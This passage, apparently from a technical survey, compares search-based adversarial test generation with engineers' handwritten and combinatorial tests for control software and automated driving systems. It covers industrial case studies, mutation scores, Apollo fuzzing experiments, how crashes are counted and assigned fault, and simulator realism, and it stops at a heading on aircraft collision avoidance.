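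Each test consists of two numbers between 0 and 1: the value at which the device first settles and the value to which the controller must then move it. The researchers scored each run on four requirements: the device must reach the new value in time, stay there without oscillating, get close to it quickly, and not swing away sharply once it is close. Varying the starting value matters because tests that always start from zero can only check how the controller handles increases.

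The tool began by sampling the space at random until it had at least ten tests in each of 100 regions, which took about 1,500 simulations on average. It then produced maps that shaded each region by how badly the controller had performed there. A Delphi expert used these maps to choose 15 regions where the controller performed badly and that were important in operation. In each one, the tool started from the worst test so far and made small changes, keeping those that made the result worse. At 31 seconds per simulation, the random sampling took about 13 hours, and the 100-step search took almost an hour per region.

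Delphi's engineers reviewed the 15 worst cases, accepted six as small deviations, and judged that nine violated the requirements. Their own tests had found none of the nine. In one, the device undershot its target by about 0.2, whereas the largest overshoot or undershoot in the manual tests was about 0.05. In another, it took 150 milliseconds to get close to the target, compared with at most 50 in the manual tests.

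The manual tests were a weak baseline, though. According to Matinnejad and colleagues, engineers in most companies run only a few simulations at this stage, choose them rather ad hoc from experience and check the results by eye. The tool ran well over a thousand. Much of its advantage probably came from running more simulations and scoring them automatically, and less from using earlier results to choose new tests. In the compressor regions analysed in detail, the small changes made the result from random sampling only 3.5 to 7.8 percent worse on average. If the same was true of the undershoot of 0.2, random sampling alone would have reached about 0.19, still almost four times the engineers' maximum.

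Simple hill climbing, which keeps a change only if it makes the result worse, beat random sampling, but simulated annealing never did, even with settings that followed published guidelines.

The engineers then repeated the nine tests on a hardware-in-the-loop rig. The three slow responses disappeared, which suggests that the compressor simulation was inaccurate. The other six violations remained, but the engineers found no defect in the controller model to explain them. They suspected the configuration parameters and expected the violations to disappear with values from real cars. All nine results were worth investigating, but none was confirmed as a software fault.

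A later project with the forklift maker Jungheinrich also had mixed results. In *Industrial evaluation of search-based test generation techniques for control systems* (2017), the researchers derived objective functions from the company's requirement documents, and their search found failures in both the control system and the model of its environment.

*Test Case Generation for Simulink Models* (2025) describes an e-bike project whose engineers had previously tested their motor controller with smooth, limited changes in the desired speed and inspected the output by eye. A search tool called HECATE found inputs that made the model violate its requirements, and did so quickly enough for industrial use. HECATE requires the inputs and requirements to be written down rigorously, which the engineer involved also found useful. Some of the benefit may have come from that step, which would improve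 handwritten tests too. The researchers don't expect the same share of failure-revealing tests on other systems.

### Seeded faults in train control software

Worst cases show how far each side pushed the software, but not how many programming mistakes its tests would catch. To measure that, researchers often plant faults themselves. In mutation analysis, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as an AND replaced by an OR. Researchers call these copies mutants. A set of tests detects a mutant if at least one test gives a different output on the mutant than on the original program. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect:

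mutation score = mutants detected / all mutants.

*A Comparative Study of Manual and Automated Testing for Industrial Control Software* (Enoiu, Čaušević and colleagues, 2017) used this method on 61 programs from a train control system that Bombardier Transportation had already delivered to customers. The programs are small, averaging 10 inputs, 4 outputs and 18 branches. They run on programmable logic controllers, which are industrial computers that repeatedly read their inputs, run the program and update their outputs. Bombardier's engineers had written tests from the requirements, as the railway standard EN 50128 requires. The researchers generated a second set of tests with the tool CompleteTest and ran both sets on 5,161 mutants.

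| Per program | Engineers' tests | CompleteTest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean mutation score | 86.3% | 82.9% |
| Median mutation score | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Mean branch coverage | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Mean number of tests | 12.8 | 7.4 |
| Estimated time | 165 minutes | 19 minutes |

The engineers' tests detected slightly more mutants, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.087). If both kinds of test were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 9 percent of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5 percent. Testing with the tool took about 90 percent less time, 19 minutes instead of 165. The 165 minutes come from three engineers' estimates because the project had ended years earlier. The 19 minutes include an estimate of the time people needed to check the results of the generated tests.

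According to *An Industrial Study on Automated Test Generation and Manual Testing* (Enoiu, Čaušević and colleagues, 2016), CompleteTest uses a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of another program, to find inputs that reach each branch. It stops once the tests have taken every branch in both directions or, in this study, after ten minutes. Because CompleteTest does not aim for failures as adversarial search does, the study compares generated tests with engineers' tests but provides little evidence about adversarial search.

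The tool's aim also explains some of the faults it missed. For example, a program might sound an alarm if sensor A or sensor B detects a fire. A test in which only A detects a fire and a test in which neither does give full branch coverage, because they switch the alarm on and off. A mutant that replaces the OR with an XOR, which is true only if exactly one of its inputs is true, gives the same results on both tests. Only a test in which both sensors detect a fire exposes the mutant, because the alarm then stays silent. The engineers' tests detected 24 percent more of the mutants with an XOR than the tool's did.

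The engineers' advantage averaged 12 percent across all logic faults and was about 13 percent for faults that inverted a signal or replaced one type of timer with another. Enoiu and colleagues found no significant difference for faults that changed constants, comparisons or arithmetic.

The researchers also checked whether the engineers did better simply because they wrote more tests. Random test suites of the same size as the engineers' detected clearly fewer mutants and reached only 61 percent branch coverage. CompleteTest's suites, when enlarged to the same size, still detected no more mutants than the engineers' tests. The engineers' choice of inputs therefore explains at least part of their result. The researchers suggest improving test generation by targeting the types of fault that the generated tests missed.

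### Pairwise and model-based tests on trains

Charbachi, Eklund and Enoiu (2017), in *Can Pairwise Testing Perform Comparably to Manually Handcrafted Testing*, compared engineers' tests with pairwise suites with full 2-way coverage on 45 of Bombardier's train programs, using 1,597 mutants. A Bombardier test engineer supplied the range of each input. The mean mutation score was 88.9 percent for the engineers' tests and 81.6 percent for the pairwise suites (p = 0.67), while the medians were 95.0 and 95.2 percent. The pairwise suite did as well as the engineers' tests or better on 64 percent of the programs. The means differ more than the medians because the pairwise suites scored very low on a few programs. Their lowest score was 13 percent, compared with 44 percent for the engineers' tests.

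Some of the low scores probably come from the way these programs handle time. Suppose a program reacts only after a door signal has stayed on for five seconds. A pairwise suite includes tests with the signal on, but if each test changes the inputs again after a moment, the program never reacts. Some of the engineers wrote tests that hold inputs for a certain time or change them in a certain order. Pairwise suites were also less predictable in size. They averaged 21 tests, compared with 13 in the engineers' suites, and the largest had 152.

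Zafar, Afzal and Enoiu (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of System-Level Test Effectiveness for Safety-Critical Software*, tested a complete fire detection system for trains at Alstom instead of individual programs. They used 50 mutants, excluding any they had found to be undetectable. A tester's 17 handwritten tests detected 86 percent of the mutants. A pairwise suite of 10 tests detected 82 percent, while a 3-way suite of 22 tests and a 4-way suite of 50 tests each detected 90 percent. The researchers also modeled the system's states and generated tests that covered every transition in the model. These 150 tests, only 39 of them distinct, detected 88 percent.

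These differences are small. The 3-way suite detected only two more mutants than the tester's handwritten suite. None of the suites, including the handwritten one, detected the mutants with a wrong timer, so engineers don't always test timing well either. The generated tests also required manual work. For the combinatorial suites, the researchers read the requirements and added the expected outputs and time limits to each test. For the model-based suite, they built the model with feedback from Alstom's testers.

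### What mutation scores leave out

Researchers use mutants because they rarely have a record of real faults. Charbachi and colleagues, for example, had no information about the faults that Bombardier's own testing had found. Work by Just and colleagues, cited by Enoiu and colleagues in their 2016 report, gives some support for using mutants instead. It found that test suites that detect most mutants also detect real faults.

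Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. If 5 of 100 mutants are like this, a perfect suite scores only 95 percent. Enoiu and colleagues left such mutants in their count, which lowers the scores of both the generated tests and the engineers' tests. Zafar and colleagues examined the undetected mutants by hand and removed those that could never affect the output.

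A more serious problem is that mutation analysis treats the original program's output as correct, so a test doesn't score higher for revealing a real fault in that program. The engineers had already used their tests on these programs, so Bombardier had presumably fixed the faults that those tests revealed. The studies therefore can't show whether the generated tests would have found those faults or could find others that the engineers had missed.

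Mutants also represent only small changes to existing code. If the programmers forgot to handle a broken sensor, there is no code for a tool to change. Of the four kinds of unanticipated failure, mutants can represent those exposed by an unforeseen value or an unforeseen combination, but not those caused by an element missing from the model or a requirement that nobody wrote. A high mutation score is good evidence that tests catch programming slips, but weak evidence that they catch failures in which a car follows its specification and still hits a pedestrian.

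Some comparisons outside control software have used real faults. Enoiu and colleagues report that Shamshiri and colleagues (2015) ran automatically generated tests on 357 real faults from open-source projects. The generated tests covered more code than the developers' tests but found only 40 percent of the faults.

### Search and combinatorial tests on emergency braking

In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (2023), Klück, Li and colleagues compared a search for failures with random sampling and with combinatorial test suites. They tested two prototypes of an emergency braking system, AEB1 and AEB2, in a simulator with a 3D environment and realistic vehicle physics. They did not include handwritten tests, but the combinatorial suites stand in for the systematic part of engineers' work.

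All the tests came from one input model, which the researchers built from Euro NCAP's scenarios. It allowed one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians, and listed the possible values for their speeds, positions and other parameters. It left out the road layout and traffic infrastructure. Using one model made the comparison fairer, because no method could find a failure simply by drawing on a wider range of scenarios.

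The pairwise suite had 978 tests, and the researchers gave search and random sampling about the same number. The search used a genetic algorithm that favoured scenarios with a low time to collision, which is the time until impact if everyone keeps the same speed and direction. Each search started with 40 random scenarios and ran for five generations, and six searches made up one run of roughly 1,000 tests. The researchers did ten search runs on each braking system, and they also did ten runs of random sampling.

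The researchers sorted the collisions into five types: collisions with the vehicle ahead, and front or side collisions with each of the two pedestrians. The number of types matters because 200 collisions of the same type may all have the same cause.

| Method | Tests per run | Failures, AEB1 | Crash types, AEB1 | Failures, AEB2 | Crash types, AEB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 10 runs | about 1,000 | 104 to 267 | 2 to 5 | 109 to 661 | 3 or 4 |
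| Random sampling, 10 runs | 978 | 29 to 52 | 2 to 4 | 18 to 49 | 3 or 4 |
| Pairwise, 1 suite | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| 3-way, 1 suite | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

Search produced about five times as many failures as random sampling on AEB1 and almost twelve times as many on AEB2. Feedback therefore helped it find failures, but helped much less with finding different types of failure. On AEB1, only one of the ten search runs found all five types, and one found only two. On AEB2, all ten runs missed the front collision with the pedestrian who crosses from the left, which the pairwise suite found.

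Klück and colleagues explain the problem using AEB1. The pedestrian who crosses from the right may step out from behind a parked vehicle or enter the road outside the radar's field of view, so the software often reacts too late. The software has more time to react to the pedestrian from the left, who is never hidden by parked vehicles and has to cross the oncoming lane first. The genetic algorithm soon finds many scenarios with a low time to collision that involve the pedestrian from the right. It selects these as parents, and their offspring mostly involve the same pedestrian. On AEB2, most of the collisions were with the vehicle ahead, and they probably drew the search away from the pedestrian from the left in the same way. The objective function did not reward finding a new type of crash, whereas the diversity reward of Corso, Du and colleagues would have.

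Random sampling also missed this type of crash in 9,780 tests on AEB2, so there must be a further reason. The ten search runs started from only 2,400 random scenarios in total. These may not have included one close to this type of crash, and five generations left little time to reach one by mutation. A longer search, or one that rewarded diversity, might have found it.

The pairwise result also involved some luck. Only one of the 978 tests on AEB2 ended in this type of crash. Full 2-way coverage guarantees such a test only if two parameter values are enough to cause the crash, and another pairwise suite for the same model might have missed it. On AEB1, the pairwise suite missed collisions with the vehicle ahead, which two of the ten search runs and one random run found.

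The 3-way suite found every type on both systems, but it was about 22 times as large as the pairwise suite. A fairer comparison is with all ten search runs combined. On AEB1, those runs found all five types in 9,957 tests, fewer than half as many as the 3-way suite. On AEB2, they used 9,417 tests and missed one type, which the 3-way suite found 286 times. A search of 21,418 tests might have found it too, but the researchers didn't try one.

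They also measured how much t-way coverage each method achieved. The figures are averages over the runs.

| Method | 2-way | 3-way | 4-way | 5-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, AEB1 | 75.7% | 30.2% | 8.9% | 2% |
| Search, AEB2 | 74.5% | 29.2% | 8.8% | 2% |
| Random sampling | 79.9% | 34.1% | 10.8% | 3% |
| Pairwise | 100% | 42% | 13% | 4% |

Search covered slightly fewer combinations than random sampling because it concentrates on scenarios similar to those that came close to a collision. It still found more crash types per run, averaging 3.3 on AEB1 and 3.4 on AEB2, compared with 2.8 and 3.1 for random sampling. Even the pairwise suite left 58 percent of the 3-way combinations untested. Researchers do not yet know how many parameters have to interact before a driving system fails, so they cannot say what level of t-way coverage would be enough.

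The failure counts also depend heavily on the mix of scenarios each method generates. In the 3-way suite, 1.3 percent of tests on AEB2 ended in a front collision with the pedestrian from the left, while random sampling from the same input model produced none. Klück and colleagues counted every collision as a failure of the braking system, without excluding those that no controller could have avoided. They also didn't validate the simulator against real driving. One of the four authors works at AVL, the company whose tool generated the combinatorial suites.

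They conclude that the methods complement each other, and suggest using search to find failures quickly during development and combinatorial testing for final assessment. The results support using both, but the pairwise suite missed a crash type on AEB1, so a final assessment would need a stronger suite and many more simulations.

### Shared patterns and a missing comparison

Search did best when a single measurable quantity captured what the testers were looking for. It found longer execution times and larger undershoots than the engineers' tests did, and more collisions per test than random sampling or the combinatorial suites. Generated suites designed to cover branches or combinations detected about as many seeded faults as engineers' tests. Studies of general software have had similar results. *Automated Unit Test Case Generation* (2025) cites an earlier review by Kurmaku and colleagues,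 who found that most studies report no significant difference between manual and automated test generation. Where papers did report a difference in fault detection, the automated tests were usually slightly worse.

Engineers did best when a test depended on knowing what the system was for, such as which signals have to stay on and for how long. Automated testing also needed engineers to supply input ranges, expected outputs and time limits, choose which regions to search, and decide which results mattered. The 90 percent saving on the train programs came mainly from writing and running the tests. No study measured the total time people spent on an adversarial search, from defining its objective to sorting the failures.

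The engineers' testing also varied a great deal between studies. Delphi's engineers had run a few simulations at an early stage, while Bombardier's had tested finished software under a safety standard. Search looked most impressive when compared with Delphi's few early simulations, but that may be due as much to the baseline as to the search. No one has yet compared adversarial search with a rigorous suite like Bombardier's.

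None of these studies compares a full driving library, such as Waymo's set of over 13,000 scenarios, with search on the same deployed system. One reason may be that researchers have only limited access to real industrial driving functions, a limit that Klück and colleagues note. A company that has both the library and the software also has little incentive to publish failures its own tests missed.

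A company could run such a comparison by giving two teams the same released version of its software, the same simulator, the same number of engineering hours and the same computing budget. One team would extend the scenario library while the other used adversarial search. Reviewers who did not know which team had found a failure would decide whether a careful driver could have avoided it and whether the existing library already covered it. Collisions and near-misses on the road in the following year would provide an independent check, because neither team could have designed its tests around them.

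## Simulation experiments on driving systems, and whether the failures are real

Most published experiments on complete driving software use Apollo, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu, because anyone can download it and connect it to a simulator. Apollo detects objects in camera and lidar data, predicts how they will move, plans a path and steers the car along it. Search tools have made it crash thousands of times. Critics object that many of these crashes are unrealistic, unavoidable or repeats of one another. The number of real failures found depends heavily on how researchers count the crashes.

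### What search has found in Apollo

*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested Apollo 3.5 on a simulated motorway and city street. The tool uses a genetic algorithm to change when the other vehicles accelerate, brake or switch lanes. Its objective function is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking. When a scenario comes close to a collision, the tool tries small variations of it. When the results stop improving, it restarts from scenarios unlike those it has already run.

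In 10 hours on each of two roads, AV-Fuzzer found 13 safety violations, adaptive stress testing found 5, and random sampling found 1. The researchers sorted the 13 into five types by cause. They then extended the search to 200 hours in total and found 46 more violations, all variants of the same five types. In 200 hours, adaptive stress testing found two types and random sampling found one. These figures come from a single campaign for each method, and the first 20 hours allowed only about 330 simulations at 3.6 minutes each, so luck may account for some of the difference.

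In one type, Apollo mistook two vehicles driving side by side for a single vehicle in the next lane and kept accelerating towards the one in its own lane. In another, the vehicle ahead hit a stationary one and stopped immediately. Apollo was travelling at 41 km/h and began to brake 7.3 metres away, but needed at least 8.75 metres to stop.

In most early tools, including AV-Fuzzer, the other vehicles follow instructions fixed before the test starts. In many tests, they therefore never get close to the tested car, or one of them drives into it. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *ADVFUZZ*, let the other vehicles respond to the car's position during the test. A vehicle in front of the car slows down, one beside it moves into its lane, and one behind it in the next lane speeds up until it has passed. A genetic algorithm chooses the starting positions and the weather. The researchers ran their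 tool, AdvFuzz, for 12 hours on Apollo 8.0, along with random sampling and three other search tools, and averaged the results of three such runs.

The most recent of these experiments, *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026), tested the part of Apollo 7.0 that plans the car's path. The researchers used Apollo's code to work out which driving situations can follow one another, for example lane following and then a stop sign. They combined 30 of these transitions with 32 kinds of behaviour by one other vehicle, then used a genetic algorithm to vary the resulting scenarios. The test oracle recorded a failure if the car collided, stood still too long, or did not complete its task, such as reaching its destination or making an emergency stop.

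The 20,635 tests produced 520 failures, of which at most 113 were collisions. In the others, the car got stuck, missed its destination or did not carry out an emergency manoeuvre. In separate nine-hour runs, SafePlanner found 10 distinct faults and random sampling found 4. Two reduced versions of SafePlanner, one without the systematic scenarios and one without the genetic algorithm, found 7 each.

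None of these experiments includes a scenario library written by engineers, so they don't show how many of the same faults such a library would have caught. Kim and colleagues compared their tool only with random sampling and reduced versions of itself, because other teams' tools test a different part of the system. The results are good evidence that feedback and knowledge of the code help a search find more faults than random sampling does.

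### How counting rules change a tool's score

The table gives the results of the AdvFuzz experiment on a simulated two-lane city road. A violation means that the car collided with something, hit a line it may not cross, or did not reach its destination.

| Tool | Tests in 12 hours | Violations | Tested car at fault | Types with the tested car at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 900 | 92 | 5 | 2 |
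| NSGAII-DT | 922 | 211 | 13 | 2 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 566 | 260 | 37 | 5 |
| AutoFuzz | 917 | 163 | 28 | 6 |
| AdvFuzz | 708 | 540 | 470 | 10 |

In one set of tests, AdvFuzz found about six times as many violations as random sampling, 94 times as many in which the tested car was at fault, and five times as many types of violation. The number of types is the most useful of these measures to an engineer who has to repair the software.

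The table also supports the critics' complaint about the older tools. For each of these tools, the tested car was at fault in no more than about a sixth of the violations found. Lu and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which an automated search produced 1,109 crashes in 240 hours and a manual review found that the other vehicles had caused all of them.

Li and colleagues, who developed AV-Fuzzer, reviewed the accidents it found and concluded that Apollo was liable for all of them and could have avoided them by braking earlier, moving to an emergency lane or detecting objects better. In the later experiment, Apollo was at fault in only 14 percent of AV-Fuzzer's violations. The Apollo version and the road had changed, but the standard for assigning fault had probably changed too. In one of the 2020 crashes, a vehicle overtakes Apollo, cuts in very close and slows down. Li and colleagues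 count this as avoidable because most human drivers would notice the other driver's intention and brake early. A reviewer who looks only at who made the dangerous move could easily blame the overtaking vehicle.

AdvFuzz applies rules taken from a model traffic code for the United States. A driver who is still changing lanes is at fault for a collision, but once the lane change is complete, the driver behind is at fault. Like the blame rule used in adaptive stress testing, these rules assign fault without determining whether the crash was avoidable. Suppose a vehicle finishes its lane change 3 metres in front of the tested car and is travelling 7 metres per second slower. Even if the tested car brakes immediately at 6 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of at least 4.1 metres to match the slower speed without a collision. It therefore hits the other vehicle and is at fault under the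 rules.

One of the tool's settings, the distance from the tested car at which other vehicles start to manoeuvre, gives some idea of how often this happens. When Lu and colleagues raised it from 20 to 40 metres, which gives Apollo more room to react, the number of violations with the tested car at fault fell from 470 to 129. This suggests that many of the 470 depended on vehicles cutting in so close that even a good driver would have little time to react. The 129 found at 40 metres are stronger evidence of real faults in Apollo.

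The fault labels also contain errors. A program assigned fault for AdvFuzz's violations, while two of the authors judged the other tools' violations by hand. The authors checked 268 of the program's decisions and found 92 percent correct, but only 76 percent were correct when the program assigned fault to another vehicle. Errors of this size could not reverse the ranking, since AdvFuzz leads AV-Fuzzer by 470 to 37, but they make the exact percentages less reliable.

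Duplicates inflate the counts at least as much as unavoidable crashes do. The researchers sorted SafePlanner's 520 failures into 156 groups by the software's internal messages and the state of the vehicles. Further analysis reduced these to 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown. Each cause produced about 35 failures on average, and one accounted for 88. AdvFuzz sorts failures by the vehicles' behaviour as well as by cause, so two of its ten types both occur because Apollo mistakes two vehicles that have crashed into each other for one.

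AV-Fuzzer had found a very similar mistake in Apollo 3.5 four years earlier. Either the weakness remained through several major versions, or the simulator draws neighbouring vehicles in a way that causes the mistake. Both teams used the same simulator, LGSVL, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

Repairing the software provides stronger evidence that a failure is real. Kim and colleagues found, for example, that Apollo sometimes could not reach a turning lane because its code allowed a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were less than 3.8 metres apart. On this road they were 3.88 metres apart, and the car stopped without telling the driver that it could not change lanes. The researchers patched this fault and three others, the failures disappeared, and they found no obvious side effects in later tests. A fault that can be found in the code and removed is real,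 even if the test that exposed it was unlikely. The other 11 root causes have not been confirmed this way. Fixing some would require new functions, and fixing others would involve trade-offs, such as comfort against hard braking, where a change might cause failures elsewhere.

### Generated scenarios compared with written ones

One experiment does include scenarios that depend on expert work. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a generator called ScenGE and compares it with five other methods, including Scenario Runner, a collection of ready-made traffic scenarios for the CARLA simulator. Each method supplied 800 scenarios based on the same eight traffic situations from NHTSA's crash typology.

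In ScenGE, a language model first reads a description of an ordinary scene and adds one dangerous road user. The model can look up traffic regulations, driving test questions and common types of crash. An optimiser then picks four of the ten background vehicles and shifts their paths to block the tested car's view and escape routes. The optimiser works on recorded paths and does not repeatedly test the car, so ScenGE uses much less feedback than a genetic algorithm.

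Liu and colleagues tested three driving programs that had learned to drive by trial and error. On average, the programs crashed in 82 percent of ScenGE's scenarios and 49 percent of Scenario Runner's. The gap was much smaller in lane changes (84 and 76 percent) than when another road user ran a red light (82 and 24 percent). The programs crashed in 75 percent of the scenarios from ChatScene, another method that uses a language model. Liu and colleagues say that both ChatScene and Scenario Runner depend on expert effort, but they don't report how many hours the experts spent.

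Scenario Runner is a weak substitute for a manufacturer's library because its developers did not choose the scenarios to expose faults in these three programs. ScenGE's crash total may also include some that were unavoidable, since its optimiser blocks escape routes, and Liu and colleagues did not count unavoidable crashes separately.

They also retrained one of the driving programs on ScenGE's scenarios. On routes it had not seen, it then crashed in only 3.1 percent of tests. If the new scenarios were about as hard as the original ones, most of the original crashes must have been avoidable. The result also suggests that the programs drove poorly to begin with. ScenGE had a smaller effect on LMDrive, a more advanced system based on a large vision-language model. LMDrive's driving score fell from 87.7 on ordinary routes to 80.4 on ScenGE's.

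### Generated crashes compared with reported ones

Another way to test realism is to compare simulated crashes with those that automated cars have had. *Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025), a collaboration between Lund University and King's College London, does this using two public collections. The real crashes come from reports that companies must file in California. The researchers kept the 282 reports in which the car was driving itself. The synthetic crashes are the 1,049 usable collisions in DeepScenario, a set of scenarios generated for Apollo using random sampling, a greedy search and reinforcement learning.

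| Feature of the crash | California reports | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| Unusual road condition, such as roadworks | 3.2% | 0% |

Some of these differences are weak evidence about realism. DeepScenario tested sunny and rainy weather equally often, so about half the crashes happened in rain. Testing both equally is a sensible way to look for faults. The California figures depend on where and when the companies tested their cars, which the reports leave out, so they are not a neutral standard. For example, a company that rarely drives in heavy rain will report few crashes in it.

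A more serious problem is that the synthetic set has no fog, roadworks, cyclists or animals, and the simulator did not support snow or holes in the road. Nine of the 282 real crashes involved an unusual road condition, which DeepScenario's searches could not have reproduced.

Song and colleagues measured how far each synthetic crash was from the nearest real one and judged the two sets to be similar. But their measure uses only five broad features: weather, light, road surface, road condition and type of collision. Two rear-end collisions on a dry road in daylight count as identical even if the tested car was hit from behind in one and ran into a slower car in the other. The comparison is therefore useful for finding what a synthetic set lacks, but it is weak evidence that any particular crash is realistic.

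### Drivers' opinions and track tests

Liu and colleagues had 30 licensed drivers watch 40 videos of ScenGE's scenarios, five for each of the eight traffic situations, and rate their plausibility and danger from 1 to 5. The average was 4.77 for plausibility and 4.93 for danger, so the drivers did not find the scenarios absurd. But they saw no real crashes or other tools' scenarios, which leaves no baseline for comparing the scores. The ratings also don't show how often such crashes happen or whether the car could have avoided them.

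The same researchers recreated two scenarios on a closed road with a real automated car, whose make they kept confidential. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from a hidden position, and the car failed to react in time in 11 of 15 runs. In the other, a scooter sped up as the car turned left across its path, and the car failed to avoid it in 9 of 15 runs. The scenarios were hard for a real car, even at reduced speed. However, the car ran different software from that tested in simulation, and the researchers did not report track runs of scenarios that were safe in simulation. The test therefore shows little about how well simulated results predict real ones.

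In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested whether Apollo's failures in simulation also occur in a real car. They searched a simulated pedestrian crossing scenario for failures, then repeated some of the unsafe and safe cases with a pedestrian dummy on a test track in California. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent were also unsafe on the track, while 93.3 percent of the safe cases were also safe there.

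Simulated failures were therefore informative, because the car behaved unsafely about nine times as often in the cases where the simulator had predicted it. But more than a third of the predicted failures did not happen, and a few of the predicted passes failed. The smallest numbers of runs that give these percentages are 5 of 8 for predicted failures and 14 of 15 for predicted passes. If the totals were that small, the true share of simulated failures that recur could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 90 percent. The experiment also covered only one car, one simulator and one kind of conflict, so the figures cannot be assumed to hold for others.

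Even a small number of track tests is useful. A team that can do only 20 track runs will learn more from cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe than from routine ones, and a search can supply those cases. The team should also include some cases that the simulator predicts will pass, because otherwise it can't discover dangerous situations that the simulator wrongly shows as safe.

### Simulators that change their answer

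Some simulated failures do not even recur in the same simulator. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. In driving simulators this can happen because the simulator and the driving software run as separate programs, and small delays between them alter the moment at which the car brakes.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Amini, Naseri and Nejati used five test set-ups with two popular open-source simulators. They found that flaky tests were common and could significantly change the results of randomised search algorithms. They also trained classifiers to recognise a flaky test from a single run. The classifiers scored between 82 and 96 percent on a measure that combines the share of flaky tests they caught with the share of their warnings that were correct. A team could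 use such a classifier to decide which tests to repeat.

Flakiness distorts search more than it distorts a fixed set of tests, because a search looks for the lowest margin and so selects unlucky runs. Suppose the car normally stops 1 metre short of a pedestrian, but random delays shift this by a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If a test from a library runs this scenario once, it will record a failure about 2 percent of the time. A search may run 100 close variants of a promising scenario, and in the worst of them the car will typically hit the pedestrian. If the search reports only that run, an engineer may spend a day on a failure that disappears when the test is repeated.

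Lu and colleagues describe a related problem in Apollo. Some of its modules slowed down after long periods of continuous simulation, which could cause violations unrelated to the modules' design. The researchers limited this by restarting the modules regularly and using fast computers. But the computer in a real car can also fall behind, so engineers need to know whether the delay could happen on the road before they dismiss the failure.

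The choice of simulator adds to the uncertainty. LG stopped developing LGSVL in 2022, and both AdvFuzz and SafePlanner ran on versions maintained by people outside the company. DeepScenario also used LGSVL, and its lead developer told Song and colleagues that vehicles could fly into the air after a collision and that weather changes took effect instantly. These flaws matter little for a first collision in clear weather, but they are reasons to check the simulator's physics before relying on it for wet roads. Song and colleagues recommend running a scenario in several simulators, because a crash that occurs in only one of them may be a simulator error. European rules on approving automated vehicles require manufacturers to evaluate any simulator they use for testing.

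Engineers could start by rerunning each reported failure. If a tool finds 100 failures and 60 of them recur in at least nine of ten reruns, engineers have 60 results they can work on. At 3.6 minutes per run, rerunning all 100 failures ten times would take 60 hours on one computer, much less than the time people would spend investigating false alarms.

### Recorded drivers who do not react

Scenarios from driving logs stop being realistic when the new software drives differently from the car that made the recording, because in plain log replay the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. These scenarios seem more realistic than generated ones because every movement in them really happened.

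Suppose a recording shows a car driving at 15 metres per second with another vehicle 20 metres behind it. In the replay, the new software detects a pedestrian near the kerb and brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. The vehicle behind continues at its recorded speed and hits the car after 3.7 seconds. A real driver who braked equally hard after one second would have stopped 5 metres behind the car. An automatic oracle records a crash, although the software may have driven more carefully than before.

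Replay can also hide failures. In another recording, a driver slows down to make room because the car signalled before changing lanes. If a fault in the new software stops the car from signalling, the recorded driver still makes room, and the test passes.

Such errors grow with the length of the run, since the new software has more time to depart from the recorded path. They matter less in short conflicts, because a real pedestrian who steps into the road one second before a collision also has little time to respond. Engineers can also replace the recorded drivers with simulated ones that brake and steer in response to the car. This removes the rear-end crash in the first example, but the result then depends on how well the simulated drivers imitate people, which is the same doubt critics raise about search.

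In many search tools, the other vehicles do not react to the tested car as most real drivers would. ScenGE's background vehicles follow fixed paths once a test begins, and AV-Fuzzer's carry out a fixed sequence of manoeuvres. The vehicles in AdvFuzz do respond to the tested car, but by getting in its way, whereas most real drivers would try to avoid a collision.

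## Evidence from aircraft, ships, drones and robots

Adversarial search has found failures in an aircraft collision avoidance system, a passenger ferry, an open-source drone autopilot and the software of several robots. The aircraft results went into the certification case for a new system, and one robot maker compares candidate releases on tests that a search produced. Most of the other researchers report failures but no repairs.

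A single case study can prove that a search can find a particular fault, provided the engineers confirm the fault. Case studies can't show how often searches succeed, because searches that find nothing are less likely to be published. Determining whether search beats handwritten tests also requires someone to write such tests for the same machine with similar effort, which nobody did for the aircraft, ferry or drone below. In most cases, the developers of the search method also ran the experiment.

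### How these machines differ from cars

Engineers who test cars can start from national crash databases. There are no comparable records for self-steering ferries, since hardly any such ferries exist, and airliners collide too rarely for their accidents to fill a scenario library. Aviation engineers therefore fit a statistical model to radar recordings of ordinary traffic in US airspace and draw simulated encounters from it.

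Simulators model contact poorly, which matters more for walking robots and robot arms than for cars, because these robots have to touch things to do their jobs, while cars mostly have to avoid touching them. Suppose a gripper holds a 1-kilogram bottle between two fingers, each pressing with 12 newtons. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each finger needs to press with only 9.8 newtons, so the gripper holds the bottle. If the bottle is damp and the coefficient is 0.35, each finger needs 14 newtons, and the bottle falls. A search that varies the coefficient can find the value below which the bottle falls, but engineers have to measure the real friction to know whether the gripper will hold the bottle.

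Some robots also take written or spoken instructions. Engineers can set a range for a pedestrian's speed, but they can't list everything a person might ask a robot to do or every way of phrasing it. The test oracle is also harder to write, because someone has to decide what the robot should do with a vague or dangerous request.

### A new collision avoidance system for aircraft

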